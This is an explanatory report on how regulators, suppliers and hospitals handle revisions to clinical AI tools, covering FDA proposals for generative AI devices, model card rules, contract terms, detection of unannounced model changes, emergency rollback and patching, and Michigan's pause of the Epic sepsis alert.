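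The FDA's starting point is that a manufacturer must evaluate the finished device as patients and clinicians will use it. Good test results for the foundation model alone are not enough. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, lists ten areas that the initial tests might cover. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. After a revision, the manufacturer could repeat the tests and compare the results with the originals.

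The FDA has not decided which revisions would need its approval. The options range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before release, with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as one possible route, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One of the 26 questions in the FDA's discussion paper is how manufacturers should detect and respond to changes initiated by the company that supplies the model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists contracts and technical controls as the mechanisms the FDA has in mind. A PCCP seems a poor fit for these changes unless the manufacturer can keep the old model running while it tests the new one.

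The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might periodically repeat the initial tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a regulatory specialist, doubts that the present rules are sufficient. These rules require manufacturers to verify a device again after a design change, but a generative device's performance may shift without a distinct change to trigger the check. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, and adds that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this trade-off in practice, although earlier guidance allows it.

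The third idea is a confidential file on each foundation model. The model company would send the file to the FDA, and a manufacturer could refer to it in an application with the company's permission. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares the model company to one that makes gel capsules for drugs. The capsule company may not want to share its recipe with the drug's manufacturer, but the FDA still needs to know what is in the capsule.

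The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the company's commitments to give notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary, and Innolitics quotes the FDA's concern that model companies have "limited incentive to disclose." Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use.

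Such files could help an FDA reviewer but would be of little use to a hospital, which couldn't read them. A promise to notify customers of updates helps the hospital only if the tool's supplier has to pass the notice on.

The FDA's digital health director has said that the aim is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but that guidance may take a while. Covington points out that the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper.

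### Industry, hospitals and clinicians

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One was *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including device manufacturers and foundation model companies. The Chamber supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It wants objective criteria for both, because two manufacturers could otherwise classify similar devices differently. It also wants the FDA to test specific clinical tasks instead of general "competency", and to develop the standards with industry.

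Innolitics is more enthusiastic about monitoring after release. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a model on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is a good one where the supplier may replace the model every few months. Innolitics also says that relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring would save manufacturers money, but it has an interest in the outcome because it sells services to them. Not all of industry wants new monitoring duties. Healthcare Dive reported that the trade group AdvaMed, in an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in use, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements and preferred to rely on existing quality rules.

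Hospitals worry instead that they may have to do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA its recommendations on generative devices on 19 October, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). In its December 2025 reply to the earlier consultation, the association had asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources, 24x7 reported. This concern becomes more pressing if the FDA accepts more uncertainty before sale, because hospitals hold much of the data on patient outcomes.

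Clinicians' groups have focused on whether the rules are adequate and who should be liable for mistakes. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, after an FDA advisory meeting in 2024, the American College of Radiology argued that the agency's approval routes needed updating for generative AI, while AdvaMed considered them sufficient. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The policy does not change the law, but if legislators adopted it, suppliers would have a stronger reason to test a new model before switching doctors to it.

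### What certified record software must disclose

A separate set of US rules requires some suppliers to describe how they update predictive tools. The federal health IT office, now called ASTP/ONC, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but developers must meet the programme's requirements to keep it, and Medicare's rules give hospitals a strong reason to use certified products.

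ONC (2024) added requirements for "predictive decision support interventions", a category that includes AI tools. A developer that supplies such a tool as part of its certified software must give users a set of facts about it, often called a model card, and keep them current. These facts include how and how often the developer updates the tool, how it monitors the tool's validity and fairness, and how often it corrects problems.

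These duties are useful but limited. A supplier might satisfy the requirement on updates by stating that it retrains the model once a year, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether the next version would arrive in March or October. The rule doesn't require advance notice of each revision or give the hospital a right to refuse it. It also doesn't require an independent company to produce a model card just because its tool connects to the certified record.

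ASTP/ONC has proposed removing the model card duties. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal would eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office gave two reasons: a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, and consistency with the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General's (2026) comment on the proposal compares the cards to nutrition labels.

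The removal had not taken effect by late August 2026, when ASTP/ONC still described it as a proposed rule. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised developers to keep their existing disclosures until the rule is final. Holland & Knight (2026) expects the model card requirements to end as soon as the office publishes a final rule, so a hospital should check for one before relying on these duties. The hospital can protect itself by copying the current list of disclosures into its contracts.

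A Senate discussion draft would specify which AI products are overseen by the FDA and which by the health IT office, and would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Comments were due by 1 December.

### Contract terms that restore a decision

The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance recommends channels for hearing about model changes, but a supplier has to follow only what it has agreed to. Hospital contracts are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know which terms suppliers usually accept. The way the software runs does limit what they can promise:

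| Term | What the hospital could request | What a supplier can realistically offer |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Written notice, 30 days ahead, of any revision that can alter outputs | Yes for planned revisions, but not for urgent security fixes or changes that the model company didn't announce |
| Fixed version | No move to a new version until the hospital agrees | Yes for software on the hospital's own servers; in a hosted product, usually for a limited period |
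| Release notes | The old and new versions of the model, changes to prompts and thresholds, and comparative test results | Mostly, though the supplier may keep the wording of its prompts secret |
| Test access | A copy of the new version that the hospital can run on its own cases before release | Yes from larger suppliers, perhaps for a fee |
| Right to refuse or delay | Permission to stay on the old version, or to switch the feature off | An off switch and a delay of some weeks; rarely a permanent refusal, because the supplier would have to maintain an old version for one customer |
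| Rollback | A return to the previous version within a fixed number of hours | Yes, while the supplier keeps the old version running |

A supplier whose tool is built on a rented foundation model can't keep or restore a version that the model company has retired. Microsoft, which hosts such models, warns customers that models may go out of service for reasons beyond their control, and tells them to design for this. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) adds that a model company might restrict healthcare uses or cut off access after a change in law. A supplier that runs its own copy of a downloadable model avoids much of this risk, but has to maintain and secure the model itself. A hospital can ask which arrangement its supplier has and what the fallback is.

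A hospital also gets less notice of a model's retirement than its supplier does. Suppose the model company gives 90 days' notice that it will retire a version, and the tool's supplier spends 60 of them testing a replacement and rewriting prompts. The hospital then has 30 days at most. A committee that meets once a month will have one meeting in that time, and if it defers the decision, the old model will be gone before the next. The hospital should ask the supplier to forward the retirement notice as soon as it arrives, even though there is no replacement to test yet.

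Some public buyers already demand notice of suppliers' changes. The State of California's *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology* requires state bodies to send a vendor's additions or modifications of generative AI after contract award to their chief information officer for a risk assessment first. The instruction doesn't apply to hospitals generally, but a hospital could borrow the wording. The word "additions" matters because it covers a new feature in an old product as well as a replacement model.

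A large health system can probably negotiate most of these terms, but a 50-bed hospital may have to take the standard contract unless it buys through a group that negotiates for many hospitals. If such a hospital can get only two terms, advance notice and an off switch would be the most useful, since neither requires the supplier to maintain a special version. Together they at least let the hospital choose between using the new version and turning the tool off.

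### Catching an unannounced revision

A hospital can also check for changes itself if the supplier lets it submit test cases. It runs a fixed set of cases through the live tool on a schedule and compares the outputs with the original ones. In 2024, Innolitics' founder suggested that manufacturers do this every night to detect when a cloud company had changed a model without telling them.

This is straightforward for the deterioration alert, because an unchanged model should give the same score to the same inputs. The hospital should compare the scores themselves, not just whether each case triggers a page. A score that falls from 75 to 68 still triggers a page, but the fall shows that something has changed. Retraining would alter nearly every score, so even ten cases would reveal it.

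A narrower revision is easier to miss. If it alters the output for a share *p* of patients, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen cases will reveal it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a revision affects 1% of patients, checking 100 randomly chosen cases would reveal it 63% of the time, and checking 300 would reveal it 95% of the time. If it affects only one patient in 1,000, checking 300 cases would reveal it just 26% of the time. The hospital can improve its chance of detecting the revision by deliberately including patients near the threshold and those in small groups, such as dialysis patients.

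For generated text, the hospital can count how many required facts the tool omits. Suppose it tests the tool each night on 40 invented patient records, each with ten facts that a discharge summary must include, and over several weeks the tool omits an average of 12 of the 400 facts per night. If omissions occur independently, chance alone would produce 23 or more in a night about once a year, so 23 is a reasonable threshold for investigating. A new model that doubled the average to 24 would have about a 60% chance of reaching that threshold on the first night and 85% by the second.

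The test cases must go through the same route as real patients, since a supplier's test server may run a different version. Using invented patients avoids sending real patients' records to an outside company again, but staff need to label them clearly so that nobody acts on the alerts they trigger. Suppliers sometimes release a new version to a few customers or a share of requests first, so one unchanged result doesn't prove that every patient is getting the old model.

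Standard Intelligence, in technical advice on monitoring third-party models, cautions that the method can miss subtle shifts and changes in unusual cases. It also can't detect drift, meaning a change in the data that reaches the tool. For example, it would have missed the effect of Clalit's new laboratory test kit, because the stored inputs contained the old laboratory values and every stored case would have kept the same score.

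A changed output doesn't prove that the tool has become worse or that the supplier caused the change. The hospital should first repeat the test and check its own settings and data connections, then ask the supplier in writing what it revised and when. In the meantime, the hospital can give the tool a new configuration number in the runtime log and record the dates of the last unchanged test and the first changed one. An investigator could then narrow down which patients the unannounced version may have scored, even if the supplier never replies.

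## Urgent revisions: acting quickly and keeping a record

A hospital that finds its deterioration alert behaving differently overnight may have to act before the supplier replies. It can switch the alert off, return it to an earlier approved version (a rollback), or install a new revision to fix the fault. These options need different evidence, and different people may have the authority to choose them.

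### Switching off, rolling back and patching

Switching a tool off usually needs the least evidence, because staff go back to working as they did before they had it. A credible suspicion of harm can therefore be enough, and one senior clinician can reasonably decide at any hour. No regulator has to agree, because device law does not oblige a hospital to keep using a product.

But switching a tool off can do more harm than the fault. The invented hospital's alert catches 20 of the 30 patients who deteriorate each week, or nearly three a day. If a fault makes it miss one more patient a day, it still catches nearly two, and switching it off would mean missing those patients too. The loss is greater if the wards cut back their own checks when the alert was introduced. In a voluntary guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to work out in advance what would happen if each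 tool were unavailable for an hour, a day, three days or a week. It also warns that staff can lose the skill to do the job by hand, and it tells hospitals to test their manual procedure at least once a year.

The case for switching off a tool at the first sign of trouble is much stronger if the tool recommends drug doses, because a wrong dose can be worse than no recommendation.

A rollback needs evidence that the old version still works. The oversight committee approved it once, but patients or laboratory tests may have changed since. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives an example using 100 intensive-care patients from 2017–2019, 11 of them with sepsis. Compared with its performance in 2008–2010, a model trained on patients from those years would miss one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89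 patients. A hospital can check for this kind of decline by running the old version on last month's stored cases. If the committee has already named that version as the rollback point, a clinician and an IT specialist could authorise the rollback together. With hosted software, only the supplier can carry out the rollback.

A new revision needs the most evidence, because nobody has used it on patients yet. Someone has to compare it with the version it replaces, and a regulator may have to approve it.

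### What a delay costs

Suppose a fault in the alert causes one extra missed case a day, meaning that a patient deteriorates and the alert doesn't page anyone. The committee meets monthly, so a fault that appears at a random point in the month waits an average of 15 days for review. The manufacturer can supply a patch after one day, but will have had little time to test it. There is a 10% chance that the patch will add four missed cases a day for the ten days it takes someone to notice.

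| Response | Expected extra missed cases |
|---|---|
| Leave the fault in place until the committee meets | 15 |
| Install the patch after one day | 1 + (10% × 4 × 10) = 5 |
| Roll back after three hours, if the old version still works | About 0.1 |
| Switch the alert off until the committee meets | About 43 |

The last figure assumes that nurses catch none of these patients unaided. They would catch some, so the true cost would be lower.

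The ranking depends on how quickly someone would notice a bad patch. If it took 40 days instead of ten, the expected loss from patching would be 1 + (10% × 4 × 40) = 17 cases, and waiting for the committee would be better. The two options are equal at 35 days. A hospital that monitors its tools closely can therefore justify patching sooner than one that doesn't.

The average also doesn't show the worst outcome, which is losing 41 cases. The patch has a one in ten chance of causing that, and a committee might reasonably prefer to lose 15 for certain. In a real emergency, nobody would know that the chance was 10%.

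Rollback looks far better than the other choices, but only if the old version still performs well. If its performance had fallen as much as the sepsis model's, it would miss one more patient in every 11 who deteriorate, or nearly six more over the 15 days, which is slightly worse than the patch. This estimate is pessimistic, since a hospital would normally roll back a few months, not most of a decade.

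If the old version works, the committee no longer has to hurry, and the hospital can spend the 15 days testing the patch properly with almost no harm to patients. A rollback point that staff have tried out may therefore help more than a faster committee would.

### What the rules provide for emergencies

US law lets a manufacturer act first and report afterwards. A "correction" is a repair or adjustment to devices already in use, and includes most software patches. The FDA may also class it as a recall, even though hospitals return nothing. Under 21 CFR Part 806, which is binding, a manufacturer that makes a correction to reduce a risk to health must report it within ten working days of starting it. If the manufacturer decides that a correction does not need a report, it must record why.

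Part 806 does not exempt the fix from the ordinary rules on new applications. In nonbinding 2017 guidance on software changes to 510(k) devices, the FDA said that a manufacturer probably doesn't need a new application for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or returns the device to its most recently cleared specification. A rollback to the cleared version should fit the second description. Retraining a model because the patients have changed fits neither. The repair that a drifting tool needs could therefore take the longest, unless the manufacturer got it approved in advance through a PCCP.

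Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding security requirements for internet-capable devices whose manufacturers have applied to the FDA since March 2023. These manufacturers must make patches available for known, unacceptable weaknesses on a regular cycle. If a critical weakness could cause uncontrolled risk, they must provide a patch as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The hospital still has to install it.

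FDA's guidance on PCCPs deals with rollback only through questions for manufacturers to consider, and it suggests no answers or time limits. The questions include whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, how the manufacturer will respond to unexpected performance problems, and, for reusable equipment, how it will check that alarms still work after an update.

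In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to report a "field safety corrective action", such as a patch to prevent serious harm, before carrying it out. In an emergency, the manufacturer can act immediately and report afterwards. This exception applies only to reporting, and a notified body must still approve significant changes. A national authority can allow a device onto its market before the conformity assessment is complete if the manufacturer justifies the request and doing so is in the interest of public health or patient safety. This route is better suited to a major crisis than to a faulty alert at one hospital.

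The AI Act will add a binding duty for hospitals once its high-risk rules apply to medical devices in August 2028. If a hospital has reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. The Act does not set out how the hospital should decide to resume use, and it has no provision for cases where suspension could cause more deaths than the fault. Hospitals will therefore need a working manual procedure before August 2028.

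US hospitals have only voluntary guidance. The Health Sector Coordinating Council says every deployment must include a rollback plan, and its sample contract terms for small hospitals include the ability to defer or reverse a significant change. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, asks hospitals to share details of AI failures, where appropriate and without identifying patients. Sharing them could warn other hospitals using the same version.

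None of these documents gives a hospital a procedure for approving an urgent new version. The Council's guide and Michigan Medicine's charter both provide for extra committee meetings, but Michigan's quorum and unanimous vote would be difficult to arrange outside working hours.

### How long reviews take

The FDA's targets come from its agreement with industry on user fees. They leave out the time a manufacturer spends answering the agency's questions, so the total wait can be longer.

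| Review | Target or schedule | Extra missed cases, at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, Special 510(k) | 30 days | 30 |
| FDA, ordinary 510(k) | 90 days | 90 |
| FDA, supplement for a significant design change to a PMA device | 180 days | 180 |
| Hospital committee that meets monthly | 15 days on average, 30 at most | 15 to 30 |
| Hospital committee that meets quarterly | 45 days on average, 90 at most | 45 to 90 |

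The Medical Device Regulation sets no general deadline for a notified body to assess a change. The Council's guide gives hospitals a sample charter under which the committee meets monthly, but a sample policy that calls only for quarterly meetings. A hospital that followed the policy rather than the charter could triple the average wait for a meeting.

### How Michigan switched off its sepsis alert

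In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that the Epic sepsis alert was going off too often. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) says the hospital paused the alert in April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's AI committee made the decision. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* identifies the committee's head as Karandeep Singh, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

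The study covered four health systems, including Michigan's. It compared the week starting three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week starting three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery. Daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

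These figures support the nurses' complaint about the number of alerts, but they do not show that the model became less accurate. The remaining patients were sicker, so more of them might have triggered an alert even if the model had worked perfectly. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that correct alerts can also disrupt care when staff are stretched, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alert for bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19.

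The committee therefore needed only to conclude that the alert was doing more harm than good on the wards at that moment, without proving that the model had failed. Installing a new model should require a higher standard than this.

Michigan also seems to have lost little by its decision, though the same decision about a better model could have led to deaths. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes an evaluation using the hospital's admissions from December 2018 to October 2019. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and generated alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model but missed by clinicians. The evaluation came out in 2021, so the committee did not have the published figures when it acted.

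An automatic check might have let the hospital act sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients triggering an alert stayed at 9% or 10% every week through the week of the first COVID-19 case, then rose to 11% the next week and 15% the week after. If Michigan followed the average, a check set at, say, 13% would have flagged the problem about a week before its pause. A check on the total number of alerts would have been slower, because the fall in patient numbers hid the early part of the rise.

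Wong and colleagues report when and why the hospital paused the alert, but not what evidence the committee saw, whether anyone objected, or what would have justified turning the alert back on. The hospital may have this information in its own files, but an outsider would struggle to learn from the published study how to make a similar decision.

### Faster change with lighter records

The best argument for acting quickly is that the harm caused by delay goes uncounted. If 15 patients deteriorate and no clinician is paged while a committee waits to meet, each case may look like an ordinary bad outcome, whereas a hurried patch that goes wrong will lead to an investigation and someone being blamed. People who are held responsible only for harm from hurried patches will tend to be too cautious.

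Paperwork also takes up the time of the few people who understand the tool. In a small hospital, the person writing the justification may be the only one who can fix the fault. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that evaluation and monitoring "should not be overly burdensome and resource-intensive". The association was commenting on monitoring in general, but an emergency makes the shortage of staff worse.

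In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, acting quickly also worked better when nearly all the revisions were good. Security is another reason to act quickly, since an attacker who has found a weakness can exploit it before a quorum meets.

### Full review first

The opposing argument is that people write emergency fixes when they are tired and have just learned that they misunderstood the system, and their first explanation of the fault may be wrong. In the Michigan case, for example, if the manufacturer had quickly retrained the model to produce fewer alerts, it might have suppressed correct alerts about very sick patients, because nobody had established whether the problem was the model or the change in patients.

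A bad patch may also harm people the original fault did not, such as patients with pacemakers. A review is most likely to catch this kind of error, but a rushed reviewer is most likely to skip the subgroup results that could reveal it.

A supplier that wants to release a new version before the end of the quarter may be tempted to call it urgent, and can describe almost any improvement as a safety fix. If the emergency route requires less evidence, it will attract revisions that would have been hard to get approved through the ordinary one.

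The argument for review is stronger for new revisions than for switching off or rolling back, which return the hospital to something it already knows. It also supports testing more than it supports paperwork. Most of the delay comes from gathering evidence and assembling people. Writing down a decision takes minutes, and ClinGuard's automatic record-keeping added about a tenth of a second. A hospital in a hurry can postpone some of the analysis, but postponing the record would save little time.

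In the dialysis case, for example, the investigator found that nobody had entered the approved threshold of 48. Correcting it carries out a decision that the committee has already made, so there is no reason to wait for another meeting. A sufficient entry might read:

> On 12 October at 13:20, we entered the threshold of 48 approved for dialysis patients in CR-2026-031; the system had been using 54. We know of seven missed pages since 22 September. The renal ward received a test page. The new configuration number is 19. (On-call medical director and clinical IT)

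### Compromises between speed and review

Several arrangements are meant to preserve both speed and accountability. They are based on reasoning and experience with other hospital systems, and researchers would need to compare hospitals to learn how well they work for clinical AI.

Criteria agreed in advance save the most time, because staff don't have to debate during a crisis what counts as unacceptable performance. But it is hard to choose criteria that staff can measure quickly. The sample change record requires a rollback if sensitivity falls below 60% over four weeks, which is a long time to wait if the alert has stopped working. Counts of pages, missing inputs and sudden shifts in scores are available the same day. They are also less reliable, as the pandemic figures show, so a hospital should use them to call in a person, not to switch the tool off automatically.

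That person needs the power to stop the tool. In the Health Sector Coordinating Council's table of responsibilities, security and IT staff activate the "kill switch" or the manual procedure. The chief medical officer is accountable when the concern is clinical safety, and the chief information security officer when it is security. The committee only has to be informed. This arrangement is sensible for stopping a tool, though it would be a poor way to approve a retrained model. The hospital still needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and a rule for faults that could be either a clinical problem or an attack.

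Elsewhere, the guide requires several people to authorise high-impact actions when a hospital disables or pauses an AI system's access to other systems. That protects against a mistaken or malicious shutdown, but it could leave a dangerous tool running while someone looks for a second person to approve the shutdown. For most clinical tools, it would be better to let one person stop the tool and require two to restart it. If patients depend on a tool from minute to minute, stopping it should still take two people, and the second should be on call.

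Automatic logging lets staff act without stopping to take notes, as long as the fix doesn't destroy the evidence. The Council tells hospitals to preserve the model, its settings and its logs before they repair anything. Switching a tool off normally leaves these intact, so staff can do this first and copy them afterwards, but installing a patch may overwrite them. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital should ask the supplier at once to keep a copy of the faulty version.

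Time-limited approval lets a hospital use an urgent revision until a fixed date. The Council's sample policy requires any exception to the hospital's AI rules to have an expiry date, a written justification and safeguards. An emergency patch could expire after the next committee meeting, but someone has to decide beforehand what happens when it does. If the patch stops running, the hospital might lose the alert, and if the approval renews automatically, the limit has no effect. The best default is to return to the rollback point if that version still works. Otherwise, the hospital needs an extra meeting before the deadline.

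Mandatory later review is the easiest promise to make and probably the easiest to neglect, because by then the pressure has gone and the patch appears to be working. The Council sets useful conditions for returning a tool to service after an incident:

- Staff have found the cause and fixed it.
- The model has passed its original tests again, as well as a test on data that represent the period of the incident.
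- Clinicians have checked whether any patients from that period need follow-up.
- The hospital has reassessed the tool's level of risk.

A hospital that installs an emergency patch will have to put the tool back into use before it can meet all of these requirements. It could meet the rest before the temporary approval expires. It should follow up on patients first, since a patient the alert missed yesterday may still be on the ward.

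Someone who did not authorise the emergency revision should lead the review and ask whether the revision was really urgent. The committee can also count how often staff use the emergency route. If a third of a supplier's revisions arrive that way, either the ordinary process is too slow or the supplier has learned to avoid it.
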